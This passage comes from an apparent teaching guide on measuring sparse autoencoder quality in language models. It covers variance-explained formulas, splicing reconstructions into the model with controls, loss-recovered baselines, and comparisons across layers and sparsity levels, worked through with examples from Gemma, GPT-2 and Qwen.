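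The pooled formula gives $9/202$, or 4.5%. The per-token ratios for the same SAE are 0.04, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 27%. The two distant points supply 200 of the 202 units of variance, so they almost entirely determine the pooled figure, while the two points near the mean contribute most of the per-token average.

The per-dimension average also depends on the direction of the errors. If each reconstruction has the right direction but is too short, so that $(10, 0)$ becomes $(8, 0)$, the FVU is $8/200$ in the first coordinate and $1/2$ in the second. If each error is instead at right angles to its point, so that $(10, 0)$ becomes $(10, 2)$, the FVUs are $1/200$ and $8/2$.

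| Formula | Reconstructions too short | Errors at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Average of per-token ratios | 27% | 27% |
| Average of per-dimension ratios | 27% | 200% |

Another drawback of the per-dimension average is that it changes with the choice of axes. If a student rotates all the points and reconstructions in the first case by 45 degrees, both coordinates have an FVU of 4.5%, and so does their average. Students can use this formula by accident because it is the default for `r2_score` in the Python library scikit-learn. The option `multioutput="variance_weighted"` gives the pooled result.

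Averaging over batches can distort the result in a similar way. If the two distant points form one batch and the two near points another, the pooled formula gives 4% for the first batch and 50% for the second, which again average to 27%. The pseudocode therefore divides only at the end.

### The dispute over SAELens and SAEBench

Heimersheim reported that SAELens and SAEBench both averaged per-token ratios. He considered the pooled formula more sensible, and neither he nor a colleague could think of a natural quantity that the per-token version corresponds to. One person replied that the per-token version looked like a bug, because the result is not a fraction of the variance and a token close to the mean can make the denominator almost zero. Heimersheim answered that people seemed to him to treat the two formulas as alternative definitions.

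They also disagreed about what the code did. Heimersheim explained that the SAELens sums for the numerator and the denominator ran over the coordinates of each activation. The code then divided one sum by the other and averaged the results over tokens in a later line. It looks like the pooled formula because the two sums are separate.

SAELens has since switched to the pooled formula for `explained_variance` and reports the per-token version separately as `explained_variance_legacy`. Old notebooks and stored scores may still list the per-token figure as `explained_variance`. A student can check which formula a function uses by running it on the four activations and the shortened reconstructions. A result of 0.955 means the function uses the pooled formula, and 0.73 means it averages per-token ratios.

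The choice between the per-token and pooled formulas matters less for ranking SAEs than for comparing absolute numbers. Heimersheim found the two roughly proportional across SAEs at the same layer, although the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. A student who uses the per-token formula throughout will probably rank one layer's SAEs correctly. Comparisons between layers, or with a paper that used the pooled formula, are riskier.

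Many papers, including Delisle and Tan, now state the pooled formula explicitly. *SharedSAE* uses it for evaluation but trains on a per-token error divided by the squared length of each activation, so its training metric and reported score are not interchangeable. Other papers leave the averaging unclear. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which follows SAEBench, prints a pooled formula but describes the metric as "computed per token and aggregated". *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a formula for one activation, with no sum or average over tokens. It reports FVUs of 0.01 to 0.18 across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B and describes them as comparable to or better than earlier results, but this is hard to judge without knowing how it averaged. Students can avoid this ambiguity by including the sums in their printed formula.

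### Mistakes with the mean

Forgetting to subtract the mean can make the FVU too low. In the four-point example, adding $(5, 5)$, a vector with a squared length of 50, to every activation and reconstruction changes neither the errors nor the correct FVU. Without the subtraction, however, the denominator grows from 202 to 402, and the FVU falls from 4.5% to 2.2%.

Failing to subtract the mean distorts FVU more for a bad SAE. An SAE that outputs $(5, 5)$ for every token has learned only the mean, so its correct FVU is 100%. Without the subtraction, its FVU comes out as 50%, and it seems to explain half the variance. Its average cosine similarity is 0.72, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean either. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of good reconstruction when the activations share a large common component.

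Real activations have large means. In one of Heimersheim's clustering runs at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, variance explained fell from 80% to 72% when he corrected the calculation. The same mistake has appeared in an SAE release.

Subtracting one mean too many is also possible. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes variance explained from the variance of the errors, adding up over coordinates before it divides:

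$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

This resembles the per-dimension average but behaves almost exactly like the pooled formula, except that a variance ignores any error that is the same for every token. If an SAE's only error were to move each of the four points 3 units to the right, the pooled FVU would be $36/202$, or 18%, but this formula would give a variance explained of 100%. Apache Spark's *SPARK 9005*, a bug report about a data-processing library, describes the same discrepancy, which disappears only when the predictor is unbiased. A well-trained SAE should have little constant error, but a student who applies the decoder bias wrongly could create a lot of it, and this would show up in the pooled FVU.

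### Putting an uncertainty interval on the result

A different sample of text would give a slightly different FVU, so the result needs a confidence interval. The usual shortcut is to treat every token as an independent observation and divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. This makes the interval too narrow, because tokens in the same document are correlated. For example, the SAE may reconstruct a whole page of code poorly. Attention also causes neighboring activations to share some information.

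A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the size of the problem. If each document has $m$ tokens, and the errors of two tokens from the same document have an average correlation of $\rho$, then the variance of the average error is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In the class setup of 200 sequences of 128 tokens, a correlation of just 0.05 gives a factor of 7.35. The 25,600 tokens carry about as much information as 3,500 independent ones, and the correct interval is 2.7 times as wide as the naive one. Adding tokens from new documents narrows the interval more than adding the same number from documents already in the sample.

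Resampling whole documents, a form of the bootstrap, deals with this without any need to estimate $\rho$. The student stores a separate set of totals for each document and then draws documents at random, with replacement:

```
for each of 2,000 repeats:
    draw D documents with replacement from the D in the sample
    add up their stored N, total, err, sq and active
    compute fvu and L0 from these sums, as before

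interval = the 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the 2,000 values
```

Some documents appear several times in a draw and others not at all. The spread of the results estimates how much the FVU depends on which documents were sampled. Each repeat has to recompute the mean and divide the new sums, because averaging the documents' separate FVUs would bring back the problem of averaged ratios. The repeats are fast, since neither the model nor the SAE has to run again.

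If the data loader cuts several sequences from one long document, students should resample those sequences as a group. If it instead joins short documents end to end, so that one sequence contains parts of several, resampling individual sequences is a reasonable approximation. *Your SAE looks solved* used this approximation, resampling 200 sequences of 256 tokens 5,000 times. One of its scores, based on the spliced loss, was 0.34 with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.47, even though the sample had about 51,000 tokens.

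The interval reflects only variation from the choice of text. A second SAE trained in the same way from a different random seed would also give a different FVU, and resampling documents doesn't measure that difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) separated these sources of variation for SAEBench's scores by training four SAE variants with three seeds each and scoring every run at nine points during training. It also found that re-evaluating the same SAE with a new seed changes most SAEBench metrics more than researchers assume. A student with a single pretrained SAE can give an interval for that SAE on that kind of text, but needs several training runs to say that one training method reconstructs activations better than another.

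## Splicing the autoencoder into the model and measuring the loss increase

Once students have the reconstruction metrics, they can splice the reconstructions into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The code is short, but most mistakes in it produce a believable number instead of an error message, so students should not trust a result until the controls pass.

### Writing the code

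A hook is a function that runs when the model reaches a chosen point in its forward pass. If the function returns a new value, the model continues from that value. For a splice, the hook must be at the exact point where the SAE's training activations came from. SAELens stores the name of this point with each SAE, and reading it from there is safer than typing it. For the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the name is `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream after the layer. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 8, it is `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream before the layer.

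The code below runs the model seven times on each batch: once to compute the SAE error, once for the clean loss, twice as a control, once with the SAE, and twice with an ablation.

```
site = sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name

replacements = {
    "clean":    None,
    "original": lambda x: x.clone(),            # control 1
    "restored": lambda x: sae(x) + error,       # control 2
    "spliced":  lambda x: sae(x),
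    "zero":     lambda x: torch.zeros_like(x),
    "mean":     lambda x: mu.expand_as(x),      # mu: average activation
}

for tokens, keep in held_out_text:   # keep: which predictions to score
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
    error = cache[site] - sae(cache[site])

    for name, replace in replacements.items():
        hooks = []
        if replace is not None:
            hooks = [(site, lambda x, hook: replace(x))]
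        logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)
        logp = logits[:, :-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
        if name == "clean":
            clean = logp
        true = logp.gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None]).squeeze(-1)
        kl = (clean.exp() * (clean - logp)).sum(-1)
        loss_sum[name] -= true[keep].sum()
        kl_sum[name] += kl[keep].sum()
    N += keep.sum()

# at the end, divide every sum by N
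```

SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` for most SAEs, because they require raw activations and TransformerLens otherwise changes the weights. The GPT-2 SAEs are designed for centered activations, however, so they need the ordinary `from_pretrained`. Gemma 3 needs a different wrapper, `SAETransformerBridge`, which is still in beta.

SAELens can also do the splice in one line, with `model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])`. This is a good check on a hand-written hook, since the two should give the same loss. `add_sae` leaves the SAE attached, so students who use it need to call `reset_saes` before the next "clean" run, or that run will include the SAE.

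The guide's Hugging Face examples only read the activations, so a group that works directly in Hugging Face has to add code that replaces them. This code must return the replacement in the same format as the layer's original output, which may be a tuple with the activations first. The group must also load the model with `AutoModelForCausalLM`, because `AutoModel` lacks the final layer that scores the next token.

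### Averaging over the same tokens

The scores at each position predict the next token, so the code drops the last position's scores and the first token. The variable `keep` marks the predictions to include in the average loss. It must be identical in every run and, as before, should exclude padding, which can change the average a lot if included.

Choosing which tokens to score is separate from choosing which activations to replace. The code above replaces the activation at every position, including the start-of-text token, whose activation can affect later tokens through attention. A student who leaves the start token's activation unchanged should do so in every spliced and ablated run and mention it in the write-up.

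Using the same tokens also makes the result more precise. Suppose the average loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If a student measured the clean loss on 200 documents and the spliced loss on 200 others, the difference would have a standard error of 0.05 nats, about half the loss increase in the Gemma example below. When both runs use the same documents, the difficulty of each document cancels out, and only the variation in the loss increase remains. To get an interval, the student can resample whole documents as before, keeping each document's clean and spliced losses together.

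### Two controls

The first control is to splice the original activation back in, which must reproduce the clean loss. A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* proposed this check after measuring spliced losses much worse than the published ones. If the control fails, the two runs differ in something besides the activation. For example, a hook from an earlier run may still be attached, or the two averages may cover different tokens.

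The second control adds the SAE error back to the reconstruction, which must also reproduce the clean loss. The code computes the error in a separate pass over the batch so that the control can also detect a mismatch between passes, such as a different token order. SAELens provides this control through `use_error_term = True`. A student who leaves that setting on will measure a loss increase of zero.

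In 32-bit precision, both controls should match the clean loss to about four decimal places. In bfloat16, which keeps two or three significant digits, a small mismatch may just be rounding error.

Both controls pass even if the hook has no effect, perhaps because the function doesn't return its result. Students can rule this out by zero-ablating the residual stream, which should raise the loss by several nats if the hook works. The controls also pass with the wrong SAE or the wrong layer, because adding the error back restores the activation however bad the reconstruction was. To catch this, students can compute FVU from the activations that reach the hook and compare it with the value they measured earlier.

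### Loss increase, KL divergence and loss recovered

The loss increase is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the true next token, $p_t$ is the clean model's probability distribution at position $t$, and $q_t$ is the spliced model's. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss increase gives the factor by which perplexity grows.

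The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

KL divergence averages the same log ratio over every possible next token $v$, weighted by the clean model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the splice leaves every prediction unchanged. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different number.

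Loss recovered puts the loss increase on a scale set by an ablation baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that raises the loss as much as the ablation does scores 0%. Karvonen and colleagues write the formula with the signs reversed in both the numerator and the denominator, which gives the same result.

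### When KL shows damage that the average loss hides

The loss increase and KL are equal on average if the clean model is well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 20% chance come next 20% of the time. Otherwise they can differ a lot, although people sometimes treat them as the same quantity.

As a made-up example, take a context that occurs many times in the test text and has only two possible next tokens, A and B. The clean model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the spliced model gives it 0.5. Whenever A comes next, the splice raises the loss by $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47 nats. Whenever B comes next, it lowers the loss by $\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or 0.92 nats. The result depends on how often A really comes next:

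| How often A comes next | Loss increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 66% | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.22 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the clean model is overconfident. The splice makes it less confident, but the increases and decreases in loss cancel, so the average loss stays the same even though the predictions have changed substantially. In the third row, the splice lowers the loss. KL is the same in each row because it doesn't depend on which token came next.

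KL is therefore most useful when the model is poorly calibrated on the test text, or when the student wants to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. It is also less noisy in small samples, because it doesn't depend on which token comes next in the text. Its drawback is memory use, since the code has to hold the full predictions of two runs at once. These take up about 2.2 GB for one 1,024-token sequence with Gemma 3's vocabulary.

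Reporting both is common. For example, the post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random vectors did by either measure.

An average can also hide how the loss increase is distributed. A commenter on the GPT-2 release described an earlier experiment with an SAE at one layer of GPT-2 small, in which most data points had about the same loss as before but a long tail had much higher loss. KL has the same limitation because it is also an average. Students should save the loss increase for each token and report the median alongside the mean.

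### The published scores for Gemma 2 2B

Neuronpedia lists splice results for the same Gemma Scope SAE whose reconstruction metrics appeared earlier:

| Run | Cross-entropy loss | KL from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.94 | 0 |
| Spliced | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Zero ablation | 12.44 | 10.06 |

The loss increase is $3.05 - 2.94 = 0.11$ nats. Perplexity rises from 18.9 to 21.1, or about 12%. KL is almost the same as the loss increase, as it should be for a well-calibrated model. Loss recovered is

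$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} = \frac{9.39}{9.50} = 98.8\%$$

This SAE explains only 75% of the variance, but on this scale it recovers 98.8% of the loss. Some of the unexplained variance may have little effect on predicting the next token. The 98.8% also depends heavily on the 12.44, which is unrelated to the SAE.

The ablated loss is the loss from guessing uniformly at random. Gemma 2 has no bias terms, so a layer that receives only zeros adds only zeros. Every token's final score is then zero, and the model gives each of its roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability, for a loss of $\ln 256{,}000$, or 12.45 nats. A score of 98.8% therefore means that the spliced model's loss is much closer to the loss of the original Gemma 2 2B than to that of random guessing.

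The gap between 12.45 and the published 12.44 is probably due to rounding. The evaluation seems to have stored its losses in bfloat16, which can only represent multiples of 0.0625 near 12, including 12.4375. Near 3 the steps are about 0.016, so the true loss increase could be between about 0.09 and 0.125 nats. This is why the code above converts the model's scores to 32-bit precision before computing losses.

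Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average activation instead of zeros. Neuronpedia doesn't list a mean-ablated loss for this SAE, but a hypothetical value of 5.0 shows how much the baseline matters:

$$\frac{5.0 - 3.05}{5.0 - 2.94} = \frac{1.95}{2.06} = 94.7\%$$

The SAE and its loss increase are unchanged, but the share of the loss the SAE does not recover has risen from 1.2% to 5.3%.

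A real mean-ablated loss would probably be higher than 5.0. If every token has the same residual stream, the later layers get no information about the text, so the model can at best predict each token by its frequency. That typically gives a loss of around 7 nats on English text. A baseline of 7.0 would make the score 97.3%, so switching to mean ablation makes this test only somewhat stricter for the residual stream.

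### The argument over zero ablation

Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even an SAE that explains the model's behavior very poorly can score highly. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but they did not think that figure showed how good the SAE was.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation score but listed two problems with it. One is that an SAE with hardly any active features can score well above zero. As L0 approaches zero, the SAE's output approaches a constant vector, which for a well-trained SAE should be close to the mean activation. A constant output carries no information about the text, so such an SAE ought to score zero. With the Gemma losses above and a mean-ablated loss of 7.0,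 it would score 57% against zero ablation and 0% against mean ablation.

The other problem is that the scale changes from one part of the model to another. Deleting one MLP's output does little harm because the rest of the residual stream is still there, while deleting the residual stream itself is a disaster. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the ablated losses for Gemma 7B, whose clean loss is 2.543. At layer 13, an SAE that raised the loss by 0.01 nats would get three very different scores:

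| Site | Loss after zero ablation | Loss recovered if the increase is 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.557 | 29% |
| MLP output | 2.588 | 78% |
| Residual stream | 30.359 | 99.96% |

The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Zeroing Gemma 7B's residual stream gives a loss of 30.4 at layer 13 but only 12.5 at layer 27. A score of 98% therefore means a loss increase of 0.56 nats at layer 13 and 0.20 nats at layer 27. The increase at layer 13 raises perplexity by 74%, which is hard to guess from the score alone.

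Mean ablation depends on the text used to compute the mean, so a paper has to describe that text before anyone can reproduce the baseline. It can also fail completely. At one attention site in Gemma 7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing the activations with their mean lowered the loss, which they traced to a mismatch between the SAE's training text and Gemma's pretraining data. Loss recovered exceeded 100% there even with the zero baseline. With the mean baseline, the denominator would have been negative, making the score meaningless.

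The main reason to keep the zero-ablation score is that it doesn't change how SAEs rank at a single site. For a given model, site and text, the clean and ablated losses are fixed, so loss recovered is the loss increase rescaled and reversed, with higher scores being better. The score also allows comparison with older papers, going back to the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023, and zero ablation needs no further definition.

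Researchers still use it this way. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper about SAEs with fewer parameters, compares designs on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. It runs each sequence three times: unmodified, with the activations at the training site set to zero, and with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. All the designs share the same baseline, so switching to a mean baseline would not change their ranking. McDougall and colleagues, who released SAEs for many sites and model sizes, report the plain loss increase instead.

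Students should report the loss increase in nats. It needs no ablation baseline, and readers can compare it between sites in the same model. If students also report loss recovered, they should give the clean and ablated losses so that readers can convert the score back into nats.

### Comparing the spliced model with smaller models

An increase of 0.11 nats is hard to judge without a comparison. One option is to find a smaller model that, without an SAE, has the same loss as the spliced model.

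The GPT-2 release post called its reconstruction scores pretty good, with a loss increase of up to about 0.3 nats depending on the layer. A commenter disagreed, recalling that 0.3 nats is roughly the gap between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 410M on the Pile, their training dataset. By that comparison, splicing in one SAE raises the loss about as much as switching to a model with one-seventh as many parameters. The release's author accepted the point and suggested describing the scores as good "as compared to our previous results".

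Another commenter guessed that something similar was probably true for GPT-2, but questioned the comparison because the GPT-2 losses came from OpenWebText and the Pythia losses from the Pile, and the two families have different tokenizers. Losses in nats per token aren't directly comparable when the tokens differ. The better test would be to splice an SAE into a larger model and compare its loss with that of an untouched smaller model from the same family. GPT-2 small can't be the larger model because it is the smallest GPT-2.

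Students can run this test on any model family that has an SAE for one of its larger models. They only need to run the smaller models on the same tokens, without an SAE. Gemma 3 1B and 270M are a convenient pair because they share a tokenizer. However, Google trained the 270M model on more text than it did the 1B model, so students shouldn't interpret a match between them as a ratio of compute.

### Converting the loss into training compute

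Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to match the loss with the SAE spliced in. In 2024, they spliced a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The conversion requires a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is

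$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Solving for compute at the clean loss and at the spliced loss, then dividing, gives the share of compute that remains:

$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{clean}}} = \left(\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}} - L_\infty}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

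This example uses the Gemma 2 2B losses with made-up constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the floor is 1.7 nats, the ratio in brackets is $1.24/1.35$, and the spliced model is equivalent to one trained with 57% of the compute. If the floor is 2.4 nats, the figure drops to 29%. A student who borrows a scaling law from another model family could easily be wrong by this much, since the floor depends on the text and the tokenizer.

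The same loss increase can be much more serious in a better model, because each further improvement takes more compute as the loss approaches the floor. With the floor at 1.7 nats, the formula implies that an increase of 0.11 nats leaves the model with the equivalent of 57% of its training compute when the clean loss is 2.94, but 80% when it is 4.94.

Gao and colleagues could make this conversion for GPT-4 because OpenAI had trained a series of smaller models with the same design. Most student groups have no such series, so it is more realistic for them to compare with one or two smaller models from the same family.

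## Comparing layers and sparsity levels

Once the measurement works for one SAE, a class can repeat it at other layers and sparsity levels. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because SAEs at different layers often also have different L0s.

### Twelve layers of GPT-2 small

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives results for 12 SAEs, one per layer, each trained on 300 million tokens with the same number of features and the same L1 coefficient. The last column below is the spliced loss minus the clean loss of 3.3 nats.

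| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Spliced loss | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 15 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 19 | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 44 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
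| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 | 0.27 |

The post rounds the clean loss to one decimal place, so every value in the last column could be off by the same amount, up to 0.05 nats. Differences between layers are more accurate because the clean loss cancels out.

Layer 0 is the easiest to reconstruct because these SAEs read the residual stream before each block, so the activation there depends only on the token and its position. Variance explained then falls at every layer up to layer 10, but the loss increase follows a different pattern. The layer 3 SAE explains more variance than the layer 5 SAE (96.97% against 94.90%) but also has a higher spliced loss (3.48 against 3.45). The mismatch is larger between layers 9 and 11. The layer 11 SAE explains more variance, but its loss increase is almost twice as large.

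### Why explaining more variance can still cost more loss

FVU ignores how sensitive the later layers are to the direction of an error. For a small SAE error $\mathbf{e}$, the loss increase is approximately

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[-\mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{e} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{e}^\top H\,\mathbf{e}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Both differ from layer to layer, and neither appears in the formula for FVU.

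In this made-up example, the activations at both layers have a variance of 100. Each unit of squared error raises the model's loss by 0.15 nats if it lies in one sensitive direction and by 0.01 nats otherwise.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the sensitive direction | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared error in other directions | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Variance explained | 97% | 95% |
| Loss increase | 0.17 | 0.12 |

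Layer A has the better reconstruction by variance explained, but more of its error is in the direction that matters.

Noise is one simpler possible explanation for the GPT-2 results. The gap between layers 3 and 5 is only 0.03 nats, and the release's author suspected that the reported losses came from a very small batch at the end of training. A class should therefore measure both layers on the same documents and compute a confidence interval for the difference.

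The SAEs also differ in sparsity. The one at layer 3 uses 26 features per token (its L0), and the one at layer 5 uses 44. The release post suggests that L0 rises because activations get longer with depth. If every activation doubles in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so with the same coefficient the penalty has half as much weight relative to the error. However, commenters who read the training code pointed out that it divided the squared error by a measure of the activations' size, which would cancel this effect or even reverse it, depending on the exact formula. The reason for the rise is unclear, but the table doesn't compare layers at equal L0.

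He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B with the same L0 targets. The residual-stream SAEs preserved most of the model's performance at layers 0 and 1, did much worse at layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved. Variance explained stayed substantial at every layer. An early layer can therefore be unusually sensitive to SAE error even when L0 is about the same, and layer 3 of GPT-2 may be a similar case. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B mix features more strongly, but they did not test this.

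Students can make the same comparison with Gemma Scope 2. Besides the four-layer sets, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of each Gemma 3 model, with L0 targets of 10 and 100.

### One SAE is one point on a curve

Because the choice of L1 coefficient or $k$ affects both L0 and FVU, each SAE gives only one point on a trade-off curve.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade-off for TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ active per token, the normalized squared error is about

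$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

This error is an FVU computed on activations scaled to unit length. For 131,072 features and $k = 32$, the formula gives 0.42. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers it to 0.34, as does making the dictionary 16 times larger with $k$ still at 32. A student who compares only the FVUs of two SAEs could easily mistake the effect of a different L0 or width for the effect of a better training method.

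To plot a curve, a group needs at least three SAEs that differ only in sparsity:

1. Choose one model, layer, site and dictionary size. Check the settings files to confirm that the training method is also the same.
2. Run every SAE on the same tokens, and record L0, FVU and the loss increase.
3. Make one plot of FVU against L0 and another of the loss increase against L0. Use the measured L0 instead of the target in the SAE's name. A logarithmic horizontal axis keeps the low values readable.
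4. Add intervals by resampling documents, and join only points that share a dictionary size.

Comparing two training methods requires values at the same L0. If no two SAEs match, students can interpolate between neighboring points on one curve. Gao and colleagues did this with straight lines on logarithmic axes. For points $(\ell_1, y_1)$ and $(\ell_2, y_2)$, the value at an L0 of $\ell$ is

$$y(\ell) = y_1\left(\frac{y_2}{y_1}\right)^{\ln(\ell/\ell_1)\,/\,\ln(\ell_2/\ell_1)}$$

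Suppose method A has a loss increase of 0.20 nats at an L0 of 50 and 0.10 at 150, while method B has 0.17 at 80. B looks better than A's first SAE, but the formula gives A a loss increase of 0.15 at an L0 of 80, so A is better at that sparsity. Students shouldn't use the formula to extend a curve beyond its last measured point.

Changing $k$ after training doesn't produce the same curve as training a separate SAE at each value. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE improves slightly when $k$ goes a little above its training value, but its squared error gets much worse as $k$ rises further. Reducing $k$ works better, though the result still differs from an SAE trained at the lower value. One commenter on the GPT-2 release reported that, on a single task, an SAE with an L0 of 50 cut down to its 10 strongest features beat an SAE trained at an L0 of 10.

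### Predicting the loss increase from FVU

Since FVU is cheaper to measure than the loss increase, it would be convenient if one predicted the other. Gao and colleagues found a case where it does. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error and the loss increase followed a clean power law:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} \approx a\cdot\mathrm{FVU}^{\,b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and students can check for it using the four dictionary sizes that Gemma Scope 2 offers at selected layers.

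The relationship is much less reliable outside those conditions. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ after training, the loss worsened less than the squared error would suggest. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs also had a lower loss than other types of SAE with the same squared error. In the Qwen SAEs from He and colleagues, L0 had little effect on average variance explained, but a larger L0 generally improved the spliced loss. A student can use a fitted line to predict the loss for another width of the same SAE, but should measure the loss directly after changing the layer, L0 or training method.

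### Why L0 is not a free choice

In *Sparse but Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that the wrong L0 makes an SAE learn the wrong features, and that the trade-off curve can hide this. A smooth curve, like the one Cunningham and colleagues found, can make any reasonably low L0 seem as valid as any other.

They tested the idea on artificial activations made from known features. In their larger experiment, 50 features occurred in correlated patterns, with 11 active on average. They trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features exactly. At 18, many features were still correct but others were mixtures. At 5, every feature was affected.

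The SAE that used 5 features at a time nevertheless had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features but could also use only 5 at a time. Training to reduce the error therefore favors the wrong features.

A small example shows how mixing features helps. Suppose there are two true features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. They occur together on 40% of tokens, each occurs alone on 10%, and neither occurs on the remaining 40%. The SAE may use only one feature per token.

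| Feature directions | Error when both occur | Error when one occurs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Mixed: $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.088 |

With the true directions, the SAE has to leave out one feature completely whenever both occur. Each mixed direction includes part of the missing feature, so the average error is much smaller, but neither direction represents a single feature.

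Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem with the opposite sign. In a five-feature experiment where the true L0 was 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Four of its features picked up a negative component of the fifth, because the fifth tended to be absent when they were present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct features are not even a local minimum of the expected squared error.

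This is a serious problem for comparisons based only on the trade-off curve. A method that found the true features would look worse than ordinary training at any L0 below the true one. Matching L0 makes reconstruction error comparisons fair, but it can't show which SAE has better features. Karvonen and colleagues had a related concern when they built SAEBench, because most earlier work relied on proxy metrics whose practical relevance was unclear.

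The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE's $M$ feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

Sharing mixed-in components should raise the average similarity between features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 tasks that involve predicting a label from a few features.

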